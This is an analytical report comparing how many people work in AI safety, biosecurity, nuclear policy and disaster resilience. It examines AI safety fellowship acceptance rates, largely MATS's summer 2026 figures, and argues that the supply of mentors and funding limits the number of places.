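# Too many junior applicants in AI safety, too few people in other catastrophic-risk fields?

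## The fields, their size and the routes into them

People in catastrophic-risk fields work to prevent, or to survive, disasters that could kill a large share of humanity. These fields include AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear policy and disaster resilience. AI safety is commonly described as having too many newcomers, with entry programmes rejecting most applicants, while funders and organisations in biosecurity, and some people in nuclear policy and resilience, say they lack people. Both parts of this contrast need checking. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests what the newest AI models can do, says that talent, not money, limits her team of 35, even though it offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Business Insider interview that the Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu,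 describes universities, think tanks and government offices for nuclear policy that have shrunk, along with the openings they once gave to new specialists, which suggests that the field does not have jobs waiting.

### What the work consists of

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves, currently mostly large language models. Some researchers try to make models do what people want, and others try to work out how and why existing models act as they do, as Qureshi (2026) explains in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Their working day is much like any other machine-learning researcher's. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as misleading users, builds a test that might provoke it, runs the test on several models and then discusses with colleagues whether the result can be taken at face value. Others study models'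 internal workings or, like METR's staff, measure models' capabilities. People in AI policy write memos for officials, draft technical standards, lobby legislators, and write or check AI companies' internal rules.

Biosecurity includes much ordinary public health, but the part that matters here deals with pathogens, mostly engineered ones, that could kill on a scale no natural epidemic has reached. Much of the work follows a plan set out in *The four pillars*, which proposes defences that should work against any pathogen: protective equipment, buildings hardened with barriers and sterilisation, early detection, and rapid medical countermeasures. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, by Chris Bakerlee (2026), gives examples of the daily work, little of which is laboratory biology. Bakerlee works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open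 Philanthropy. He wants people to stockpile respirators for critical workers, test whether companies that synthesise DNA would sell dangerous sequences to the wrong customer, and show officials what a novice can learn from an AI model about designing a pathogen. He also wants instructions for turning a bedroom into a cleanroom with fans, filters and tape. In rough trials with only tape and towels, his colleagues cut the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold. His target is for untrained households to achieve a thousandfold reduction in coarser dust and maintain it for a week.

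Nuclear policy happens largely inside governments. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security* describes how the US Defense Department asked two young staffers, Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, to review its nuclear doctrine in 1981. They found that the guidance called for some restraint in targeting, but the war plans called for hitting as many targets as possible, as fast as possible. They rewrote the guidance. Seven years later Miller reviewed the targeting again and concluded that the United States could halve the number of strategic weapons it "required". This kind of work involves reading documents, finding inconsistencies between them and persuading a superior that they matter. Researchers and campaigners also work outside government, often in very small teams. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Information Project*, whose analysts estimate the size of the world's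 arsenals from public evidence, consists of its director, Hans Kristensen, and three named collaborators.

Resilience work prepares for the case where prevention has failed. Its best-known organisation is ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how people would eat, keep warm and get water if a nuclear winter or infrastructure collapse cut off the usual supplies. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (Garcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen papers from one year. One shows how to convert a household oven into a wood-burning stove, another examines cars modified to generate electricity from wood gas, and a third models how deeper frost could freeze the water pipes of more than two billion people. ALLFED's policy staff also press for a rule that would automatically pause American biofuel production in a global food shock, so that people could eat the crops.

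These fields overlap, so anyone counting the people in each has to decide where to place those who work across them. ALLFED also studies emergency air filtration for pandemics, and Bakerlee's biosecurity list includes larger national food stockpiles.

### How many people do it

The usual figure for biosecurity is Bakerlee's count of about 160 people worldwide who work full-time to reduce existential risk from biology, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. He publishes no list or method, but as a funder in such a small field he is well placed to know most of its members. Perhaps fewer than 30 people work on the physical and medical defences, though that is a guess. Bakerlee estimates that about ten people work on mirror life, bacteria that someone might one day build from mirror-image molecules and that could evade immune systems.

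Bakerlee's count of 160 people uses a narrow definition that leaves out vaccine developers and the officials who prepare for ordinary pandemics, though some of their work would matter a good deal in the worst case. He also compares the 160 with the "200+ organizations" in AI safety, which is awkward because one figure counts people and the other counts organisations.

Qureshi cites a 2025 analysis that estimated that 1,100 people work in AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical roles. The method was to list every organisation that a search turned up, estimate from its website how many full-time equivalents worked there (two half-time staff make one), and add up the results. Including broad institutes whose staff spend only part of their time on catastrophic risk can inflate the total, but the count also misses academics whose groups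 do not call their work "AI safety". Qureshi thinks the omissions matter more and estimates that the field has "a few thousand" people.

The AI companies are the hardest part to count. Olson (2026) roughly estimated their safety staff in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with around 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure in the 2025 analysis was 25. Hiring cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size within months. The counts probably differ mostly because they define safety differently, since a company's safety teams also handle everyday misuse of its products. Mentat notes that the larger figure comes without a definition.

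AI safety has somewhere between 1,100 and a few thousand people, compared with about 160 in the comparable part of biosecurity. That makes it about seven times as large on the low estimate, and nearly twenty times as large if "a few thousand" means 3,000. Both ratios are very rough, but it is hard to think of a correction that would make the biosecurity group the larger one.

An older estimate of 400 people working on AI safety still circulates. It comes from *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), which took the geometric mean of three estimates and gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The 400 excludes people in supporting roles, and Hilton guessed that there were about 800 of them. The rise from 400 to 1,100 therefore probably reflects both real growth and a change in who gets counted.

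Nobody has a proper count of the people working in nuclear policy. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a profile from about 2024, says "We're not sure" and then offers a crude calculation. Governments spend perhaps $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. Because little of that goes towards preventing a large nuclear war, the profile reduces the figure to $1 billion, divides it by a salary of $50,000 and gets 20,000 people. Using the full $10 billion would give 200,000, so the result depends almost entirely on a judgement about how useful the spending is. The other figures are far smaller. Three of the largest non-governmental organisations have about 70 staff between them, and about 30 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, work on the issue. 80,000 Hours' career guide to the field puts the number of people with a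 real say in decisions bearing on nuclear risk at "several hundred". These smaller numbers are relevant to somebody hoping to join a think tank, but not to somebody considering a career in the US Department of Energy.

There is no headcount for resilience either. ALLFED is, by its own description, the only organisation devoted solely to catastrophic failure of the food system, so its size is a rough guide to the size of that field. In 2022 it took on six research associates, four operations staff, five interns and 42 volunteers. Garcia and colleagues report that it halved its budget and restructured in 2025 after its main funder cut back. This suggests that food resilience has tens rather than hundreds of paid specialists. National emergency agencies employ many more people who plan for power cuts and shelter, but nobody seems to have counted separately those who plan for a global disaster.

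### From course to job

A newcomer to AI safety usually begins with a course. BlueDot Impact, a training non-profit, offers introductory courses in both AI safety and biosecurity. The newcomer then does a small independent project, perhaps at a weekend hackathon, followed by a fellowship in which a mentor, an experienced researcher or practitioner, supervises a project. By the end, they have something to show employers, such as a paper, a policy report or a working tool, and the last step is a job. Courses, fellowships and mentored projects that help people enter a field are all entry programmes.

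A handful of bodies recur along the way:

- MATS is a full-time fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, that places participants with established AI safety researchers.
- SPAR, which the organisation Kairos runs, matches people with mentors for part-time, remote projects.
- Pivotal runs research fellowships in AI safety and now a biodefence fellowship as well.
- Coefficient Giving funds work in both AI safety and biosecurity, and also gives grants to individuals who want to change career.
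- 80,000 Hours publishes career research, advises people one to one and keeps a widely used job board.

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists entry programmes that accept outsiders, have a defined cohort, curriculum or mentorship, and are either paid or free. Most don't require a doctorate or earlier publications. But they run once or twice a year with short application windows, and by October many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed. Someone who finishes a course just after applications close may wait half a year for the next chance.

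In programmes built around mentors, an applicant is often trying to join one person's project, and a candidate who suits one mentor may be of no use to the next. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, describes reading faculty pages, then mentor pages, "project after project", and reports mostly rejections after some months of applying specifically in AI safety.

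Biosecurity has a similar but newer sequence. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a post by a member of the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, lists courses from BlueDot and the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, then fellowships from Pivotal, SPAR and others, then hackathons, programmes for founders, and funders. The route into nuclear policy is less structured. Many of the jobs are in government and require a security clearance, and people reach the senior ones through broad national-security careers. When the Federation of American Scientists announced a bootcamp for new open-source nuclear analysts in the summer of 2025, it called the event the first of its kind. Judging by ALLFED's intake, newcomers to resilience are most likely to start as volunteers.

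Many people skip steps. A senior security engineer, for example, can go straight into a job. Some juniors repeat a step, taking two or three fellowships in a row because they haven't found a job.

### Applicants, places and vacancies

Much of the confusion about queues and shortages comes from conflating applicants, applications and places. Most people who are serious about entering a field apply to several programmes, so there are more applications than applicants. Suppose 100 people each apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship has ten places. Each fellowship rejects 90% of its applications, but if nobody takes two places, 50 of the 100 applicants get in somewhere.

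A place is a position in an entry programme. It lasts weeks or months, and it exists because a mentor has time and a funder has paid for a stipend, whether or not any employer needs another junior researcher. A vacancy is a funded job that an organisation is trying to fill. There can therefore be a long queue for places while vacancies stay open for a year. Most applicants SPAR turns down are not people METR would hire at $503,000, and METR's difficulty in hiring does not create more places for them.

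The terms "place" and "vacancy" don't describe the biosecurity shortage well. Bakerlee says he lacks "owners", people who would take responsibility for one of his ten projects and see it through, with funding, introductions and advice from his team. In many cases no employer exists yet, and the owner would have to set one up. Such a role will not appear on a job board, and a rejected fellowship applicant cannot fill it by sending in a CV.

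## How many people apply to AI safety programmes and how many get in

MATS probably publishes the most detailed figures on people trying to enter AI safety. In May 2026, MATS (2026) analysed the applications to its last five cohorts, counting each person once per cohort. For summer 2026, its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%.

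### The summer 2026 round at MATS

Applicants first filled in a form about their background, experience and motivation, and ticked the research tracks that interested them. A large language model then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, which removed only 212 applicants, about one in ten.

In the second stage, a language model graded each applicant's materials against written criteria. This stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of all applicants. Three quarters of applicants had selected the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. Scores for that track were weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution (mostly machine learning and software engineering) and 15% for soft skills. Applicants whose experience was far from the mentors' work lost up to 40% of their marks for research.

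That left 804 people, who applied to particular mentors or small groups of mentors. The mentors assessed 519 of them further, usually through a work test or an interview, and put 189 on a ranked list. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. In the end, 108 people accepted an offer, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. That analysis has 1,059 people at the mentor stage instead of 804, apparently because it includes everyone with an application to a mentor on file.

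The odds varied by track:

| | Everyone | Empirical | Theory | Policy and strategy | Technical governance | Compute infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 | 445 | 373 | 277 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 | 402 | 341 | 214 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 638 | 229 | 201 | 157 | 69 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 147 | 75 | 30 | 25 | 14 |
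| Offered a place | 126 | 107 | 36 | 17 | 20 | 6 |
| Offers per application | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 2.2% |

The track columns overlap because applicants could tick more than one track. An applicant who ticked both empirical and theory and then got an offer counts as a success in both, whichever kind of mentor chose them.

The differences between individuals were much larger than those between tracks. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by their second-stage score. Mentors ranked fewer than 1% of the bottom fifth, about 3% of each of the next two, 8% of the fourth and 29% of the top fifth. Part of this gap arose because the score largely decided which applicants the mentors saw, and it doesn't prove that the score picks out good researchers. Still, almost no applicant actually had a 5.7% chance. A strong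 applicant had perhaps one chance in four or five, and most of the others had close to none.

### How many of the rejected were good enough

In total, 2,077 people finished the round without an offer, including those on the waiting list. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts rejected applicants into four groups: near misses, whom a programme would have accepted if it had more places; people who need more training; long shots; and people on the wrong track, such as someone suited to governance who applies for technical work. It doesn't estimate the size of each group, but the MATS figures allow a rough estimate.

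The 63 people on the waiting list are the clearest near misses, because at least one mentor group had ranked each of them. They make up 3% of the applicants without an offer. If MATS had accepted all 63, its cohort would have grown by half and its acceptance rate would have risen from 5.7% to 8.6%. On this reading, a lack of places explains only a small part of the rejections.

The figure of 63 is probably too low, because a mentor who can supervise two people has little reason to rank ten. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats a ranking as the cleanest sign that the process picked somebody, because cohort size formally limits offers but not rankings. Mentors would probably still rank more people if they had more places. A generous count adds the 330 people whom mentors tested, interviewed or otherwise considered but did not rank, which gives 393, or 19% of those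 without an offer. Some of the 330 presumably did badly in the test or interview, so the true number of near misses among people the mentors considered lies somewhere between 63 and 393.

The 1,187 applicants who did not pass the second stage are harder to judge, because mentors never saw most of them. But mentors did want some applicants with low scores. MATS added a group of them to the mentor stage, and mentors ranked 11% of the 118 for whom it reports a result (about 13 people), compared with 24% of the 804. MATS may have had good reasons for picking those 118, in which case the rate for everyone else below the cutoff would be lower.

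SPAR's *Advice for applying* says, without giving figures, that mentors often have more strong candidates than openings and that the difference between an accepted and a rejected candidate can be small.

### Other programmes, and the trend

Pivotal says in the call for its summer 2026 fellowship in London that it accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. With about 25 fellows in a cohort, a 3% rate implies roughly 800 applications.

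GovAI, a London research organisation that works on AI governance, is far more selective. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 18,000 applications and 81 fellows across three cohorts of its seasonal fellowship, an acceptance rate of under 0.5%. The director's letter in the same report gives 74 fellows, which barely changes the rate. These figures count people who took part, so the rate of offers must have been slightly higher. It is not clear why GovAI attracts so many more applicants than MATS. Perhaps more people feel able to apply for governance research, which doesn't require them to write code.

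SPAR is less selective. It accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, according to yeedrag, a pseudonymous applicant who wrote about a season of applications. SPAR's remote projects are unpaid, so an extra participant requires little beyond a mentor's time. yeedrag also repeats a second-hand figure of about 1% for ERA, a paid, in-person fellowship. ERA's *About the Fellowship* confirms only that roughly the top 20% of applicants get a first interview.

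Two other large programmes publish their size but not their number of applicants, so their acceptance rates can't be calculated. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects up to 45 fellows in the round described in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

Getting in has become harder over the longer run. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. These rates may not be directly comparable, because the 4.3% is a share of everyone who submitted the first form. Among those who completed every stage of the 2025 application, the rate was about 7%.

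MATS's acceptance rate rose from 4.3% in summer 2025 to 5.7% in summer 2026 if people who got no further than the first form are counted in both years. The 7% rate given for summer 2025 probably counts only completed applications. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 of these for that summer, and 7% of that is about 100 people, a plausible cohort. The same series lists 2,210 for summer 2026 (before MATS removed seven duplicates), but that figure includes people who completed only the first form, so the 7% and 5.7% rates don't show a fall.

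Pivotal's rough guess is that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed about the same over the last two years, because the programmes grew as fast as interest did. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of applicants who passed the mentors' bar in each of the last four cohorts, by gender. Across the groups, 9.1% passed in winter 2024–25, then 6.6%, 9.7% and, in summer 2026, 7.8%. The definition of passing changed halfway through, and people who didn't state their gender are missing, so small changes aren't meaningful, but there is no steady fall. Most of the drop from 33% in the MATS series must have come before 2025, which is mostly before the period Pivotal describes.

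GovAI's figures fit Pivotal's account even better. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, but the number of fellows rose by 125%, from about 36 to 81, so the share who got in rose slightly, from 0.37% to 0.45%. Other programmes have also expanded. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, and SPAR offered more than 130 projects that spring, about 50% more than in the previous round. There are therefore many more applicants than in 2024, but the share who get in has not noticeably fallen. Pivotal also thinks the weakest person it admits is about as good as before, although the best applicants have become more exceptional.

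### How many people finish a fellowship each year

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The acceptance rates come from the author's unpublished research, and the paper doesn't break down the total by programme.

The estimate's order of magnitude looks right. MATS places about 120 people in each of its three cohorts, and GovAI planned for about 100 over the year. SPAR took roughly 300 people in one round in 2025. If its numbers grew in line with its projects, two rounds a year would come to around 900. If the estimate includes part-time programmes like SPAR, these three would supply more than 1,300 of the total, and a large share of the year's "fellows" will have done a few months of unpaid work alongside a degree or a job, rather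 than a full-time programme like the ten weeks at MATS. If the estimate excludes part-time programmes, there must be more full-time programmes, or larger ones, than the best-known ones suggest.

Either way, the number is very large for the size of the field. Qureshi cites a 2025 headcount of 1,100 people working in AI safety, so the fellowships would turn out about twice that many people in one year.

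Some of those fellows did more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which follows more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and another 13 who had done so between GovAI and ERA. Anyone who finishes SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn counts twice in a yearly total of completions. The overlaps in that data are small compared with the number of alumni, so they lower the estimate only slightly.

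*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. At least a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships it identifies did so despite receiving plenty of applications, and it suggests that they may have struggled to find applicants who met even the basic requirements. IAPS says that the size of its cohort will depend on the quality of its applicants. A programme can therefore reject 97% of its applicants and still have unfilled places, and adding more places would achieve nothing unless the programme also lowered its standards or attracted different people.

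### Why acceptance rates overstate the surplus

Acceptance rates are also low because people apply to several programmes at once. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes of 50 places, each programme accepts 5% of its applicants, but the 250 places are enough for a quarter of the people.

The full quarter gets in only if the programmes fill all their places. If all five prefer the same 50 people, those 50 each receive five offers and turn down four, which frees 200 places. The programmes can fill these from their waiting lists, so that 250 people still get in, but if the refusals come too late, only 50 do and 200 places stay empty. If each programme instead chose its 50 at random, each applicant's chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and few offers would be turned down. Real programmes are somewhere in between, because they look for similar qualities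 but their mentors have different tastes. Late refusals could therefore account for some of the unfilled places, alongside a shortage of suitable applicants.

SPAR applicants apply to individual projects, and its figures show the same effect within one programme. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If mentors decide independently, someone who applies to eight projects needs only about a 5% chance on each to have a 33% chance overall. People who applied to just one or two had a higher chance on each application, around 9%, despite their much lower chance overall. The number of applications may not explain the whole difference, since people who apply to ten projects may also be keener or better prepared. The choice of projects matters too, as the most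 popular one that autumn drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five.

yeedrag's season shows how this works across programmes. He applied to seven and received three offers, from SPAR, from ERA and from Astra, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley. He did SPAR in the autumn, then accepted Astra, declined a final interview with another programme and gave up the ERA place. MATS and one other programme rejected him, so in their statistics he is part of the surplus. By his own tally the applications took about 60 hours, more than a third of it on MATS. The later ones were cheaper because programmes ask similar questions and he could reuse his answers. MATS and Astra even accept the same coding-test score and references. With costs like these, a serious applicant has every reason to apply widely, and rates fall everywhere without a single extra person joining the queue.

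About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants (567 people) had applied to an earlier cohort, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. MATS can't tell whether the returning applicants had improved, had learned how to fill in the form, or had tried again because they were close the first time. Adding up rejections over several years will count many of these people more than once, including some who eventually got in.

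The figures are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out people who see a 3% acceptance rate and decide not to apply. Pivotal is worried enough about this to tell readers that the rate shouldn't be the main factor in their decision.

The number of different people who apply to AI safety programmes each year is unknown, but GovAI's 18,000 applications give a rough sense of scale. If 18,000 different people applied in a year, 2,000 to 2,500 places would be enough for 11% to 14% of them. That is several times the acceptance rate Pivotal reports, but it would leave more than 15,000 people a year without a place. The true number of applicants could be lower, because some people will have applied to more than one of GovAI's three cohorts, or higher, because many technical applicants never apply to GovAI.

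## Why the supply of mentors limits the number of places

Thousands of people a year probably look for a place in AI safety and don't get one. The usual explanation for why programmes don't add places is that each one needs a mentor and too few people in the field can do the job. There is decent evidence that experienced supervisors are scarce. But MATS, which often makes this argument, accepted only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 cohort, so a lack of willing mentors can't be the only reason.

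### How much time a newcomer takes

The meetings themselves are short. At MATS, a mentor and a fellow meet for 30 minutes a week by default, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*. The programme description in MATS's *Summer 2025* promises fellows at least an hour a week, plus more frequent messages. Over ten weeks, that comes to five hours by the first figure and at least ten by the second.

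Most of a mentor's work probably happens outside the meetings. A mentor has to think of a project that a newcomer can finish in ten weeks, choose a fellow from the applicants, and read the results closely enough to notice when they are wrong. If this takes four hours a week for each fellow, a researcher with a full-time job who can spare eight hours can supervise two people. If she takes a third, each gets less than three hours, and all three learn less because she starts to skip slow tasks such as checking a surprising result.

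Actual loads at MATS are lower than in this example. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, an average of 1.2 fellows per mentor. Some mentors supervise a group together, so the average doesn't show how much any one mentor does.

Most fellows also stay longer than the advertised ten or twelve weeks. Ryan Kidd, who has led MATS's growth since 2022, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 75% go on to an extension of six months or more. MATS takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). These figures imply that around 110 people are in an extension at any time, nearly as many as in a new cohort. If they still need their mentors, those mentors have less time for new fellows.

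Senior people can manage far more staff than this if the staff need little help. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A manager who spent a whole 40-hour week on 18 people would have a little over two hours for each, so she couldn't take on even a promising junior who needed four.

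### The MATS interviews

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, safety businesses and government. He wanted to know what skills they needed and what stopped them hiring, mainly in technical work. His report summarises their impressions without giving the number of people who held each view. MATS chose the organisations, few interviews were about governance, and MATS has a stake in the answer because it raises money to train and mentor people.

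Teichman's main finding is that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise. Even where there is money, he writes, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls, though he gives no figure for that limit. An organisation that grows too fast can also overwhelm its supervisors. Organisations respond by hiring people who need hardly any supervision, typically experienced researchers who can choose their own problems. A few larger organisations had people free to supervise, but internal limits on headcount stopped them hiring.

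Employers who can't spare time to train people also need to avoid hiring the wrong person. Teichman found that they put most weight on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on praise from a colleague whose standards they know. They give little weight to academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Application data from MATS partly support this. Among the types of reference, those from AI safety organisations best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. But they were only modestly related to how well mentors later rated a fellow's work, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that relationship. A reference from a known colleague may therefore help someone get hired without being strong evidence that they are good.

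A shortage of mentors is worse for newcomers than a shortage of teachers would be, because a mentor is also the person most likely to write the reference that employers trust. Someone who can't find a mentor misses out on both the training and the evidence of it. Even a fellowship may not provide enough evidence. Some of Teichman's interviewees said that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, and they wanted longer trials. Others wanted shorter trials, of about four weeks, so that they could see many more candidates, even though the research would suffer.

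Teichman also asked how AI tools had changed the work. Some teams at the leading AI companies told him that their processes had "completely changed" in three years and that they were moving towards agents that write whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors, because they could see when the code was badly designed and send it back with corrections. Juniors often accepted bad code that somebody then had to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people who can decide which research is worth doing and check what the AI systems produce.

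If that is right, AI tools raise the standard that juniors have to meet. A team that supervised a newcomer used to get extra labour in return, and an agent now supplies much of that labour. Coding agents have improved a lot since late 2025, so juniors may let fewer bad designs through, but demand for juniors may also fall sooner. Kidd is more hopeful about young applicants, because they have often used the newest tools more than people in established jobs have. He says that the median age of MATS fellows is 27 and that a fifth of them have no bachelor's degree.

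The forecasts deserve some caution. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues carried out 31 similar interviews for MATS. When a reader asked how well that report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked, but that the report seemed to have been right about the direction of change.

### How fast mentors can multiply

The shortage of mentors matters more because programmes can't produce new ones quickly. A fellow who has just finished a first project usually can't design one for somebody else. That takes what researchers call research taste, the ability to pick a promising question, limit it to a sensible size and know when to give up on it. People mostly acquire it by doing research for several years.

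A small model shows how much this delay matters. Suppose each mentor trains one person a year, and one trainee in ten becomes a mentor three years after finishing. Nobody leaves. If Mₜ is the number of mentors in year t, then

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + 0.1 × Mₜ₋₃

The last term is the tenth of the people trained in year t−3 who are now ready to mentor. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate g, the equation becomes g × (1 + g)³ = 0.1, so g is about 0.08. The number of mentors, and therefore the number of places, grows by about 8% a year and doubles in about nine years.

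If applications grow by 80% a year in the meantime, there will be nearly six times as many after three years, while the number of places will have grown by about a quarter. A programme that accepted 10% of its applicants at the start would accept about 2% at the end, without anyone raising the standard.

Growth depends much more on how many trainees become mentors than on how long they take. If two in ten become mentors instead of one, growth rises from 8% to about 14%. If one in ten does so after only one year, growth rises to just 9%. If 5% of mentors stop each year, perhaps to change jobs or return to their own research, growth falls from 8% to about 4%. For 25% growth, almost half of all trainees would have to become mentors, or each mentor would have to train about five people a year.

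Adding applicants has no effect on growth in this model because the mentors are already fully occupied. In reality, a larger pool could help a little, because programmes could pick people who need less supervision or are more likely to stay in the field and mentor others.

The model assumes that all mentors are former trainees, which is too pessimistic. Professors, industry engineers and other experienced researchers also move into AI safety, and some can supervise almost immediately. If such people add 10% to the number of mentors each year, total growth doubles to about 16%.

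### The growth figures from MATS

In late 2025, Kidd reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to be a MATS fellow were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications to be a mentor by 2.2, but "deployed research talent" by only 1.25. He concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraints on the field. He said at the top of the post that it was full of "hot takes" and that he had a conflict of interest because he runs a training organisation.

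His figures for applications to MATS were lower by January 2026. He told The Cognitive Revolution that fellow applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, depending on how one counts, and mentor applications by a factor of about 1.5. Either way, the number of people offering to mentor is growing about as fast as the number who want to be mentored, or faster. This is much faster than the 8% in the model, although people can offer to mentor before they are good at it. Advertising may also have drawn in some people who could have mentored years ago.

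The 1.25 measures growth in the field's staff, not in mentors or places. In the interview, Kidd attributed it to Stephen McAleese's headcount of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which gives a total of 1,100 people. McAleese estimated growth of about 30% a year among non-technical staff and about 21% among technical staff, for a weighted average of 25%. Kidd's comparison therefore shows that jobs are growing more slowly than interest. A shortage of supervisors inside organisations could explain this, but so could a shortage of funded posts or of applicants whom employers want.

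### Why MATS turns mentors away

The strongest evidence against a simple shortage of mentors comes from MATS's mentor selection. In a reply under his post, Kidd wrote that MATS accepted every mentor in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, almost three times the 80 places MATS expected to have.

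One reading is that most of these people were not good enough. MATS asks outside experts to judge its mentors. It used 12 advisors in an earlier round, and Kidd describes the present committee as 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations. If only a quarter of volunteers meet a reasonable standard, MATS can have many volunteers and still be short of good mentors. If it had accepted 27% of the 87 and given each accepted mentor the average number of fellows requested, about 2.6, it would have filled only 60 of its 80 places.

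But the committee judges which research is worth supporting as well as who can supervise it, and MATS adjusts the result to keep a range of topics. Kidd says, for instance, that the committee has tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, and he suspects that governance research is harder to do well. Someone MATS rejects could be an excellent supervisor of work the committee considers less important, so the 27% doesn't show what share of volunteers can supervise.

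People in the field also disagree about what good mentoring should produce. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied to Kidd that the median MATS participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and that half could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Another commenter accused MATS of dropping mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment; Kidd said this referred to two people and had been a tough decision. He also rejected Habryka's claim, saying that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently improved. A later MATS analysis doesn't support either of them very well, since mentors' average ratings of participants stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, with no visible trend. Mentors don't seem to have found participants worse as MATS grew, though the mentors changed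 over the same period, and some may want different things from participants than Habryka does.

Money and staff limit places too. In explaining its selection for winter 2024–25, MATS said that it had more prospective mentors than it could support. Its 2026 job advertisement lists "funding, office, housing, research management capacity" as constraints on how many fellows each mentor gets. Yet the same advertisement asks for someone to headhunt mentors, which suggests that MATS still has fewer good mentors than it wants.

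Places are expensive, but funders could pay for more of them if they thought them worth the price. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, as well as housing, food and travel. Stipends and computing alone could cost $5.2 million for a cohort of 120, although Kidd says most fellows spent far less than their computing budget when it was $12,000. He describes Coefficient Giving as having very large sums to spend, and says hiring managers tell him they have the money but can't find people who meet their standards.

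Places and jobs therefore have different limits. A shortage of senior people does seem to limit the number of jobs, since Teichman's interviews and Kidd's conversations with employers both point to one, though both sources come from MATS. The number of willing mentors clearly didn't limit places at MATS in winter 2024–25. With more money, rooms and staff, MATS could have run a larger cohort by accepting mentors it ranked lower. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much worse those mentors were, which the acceptance rate and growth figures can't show.

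### What can relieve the limit

MATS saves mentors' time mainly by employing research managers. The mentor discusses the research, and the research manager helps the fellow with nearly everything else, including accountability, planning and grant applications. Going by MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, a team of three or four managers supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)* gives a Berkeley salary of $130,000 to $200,000. If one manager supports ten fellows in each of three cohorts a year, a salary of $165,000 comes to $5,500 per fellow, which is small compared with the stipend.

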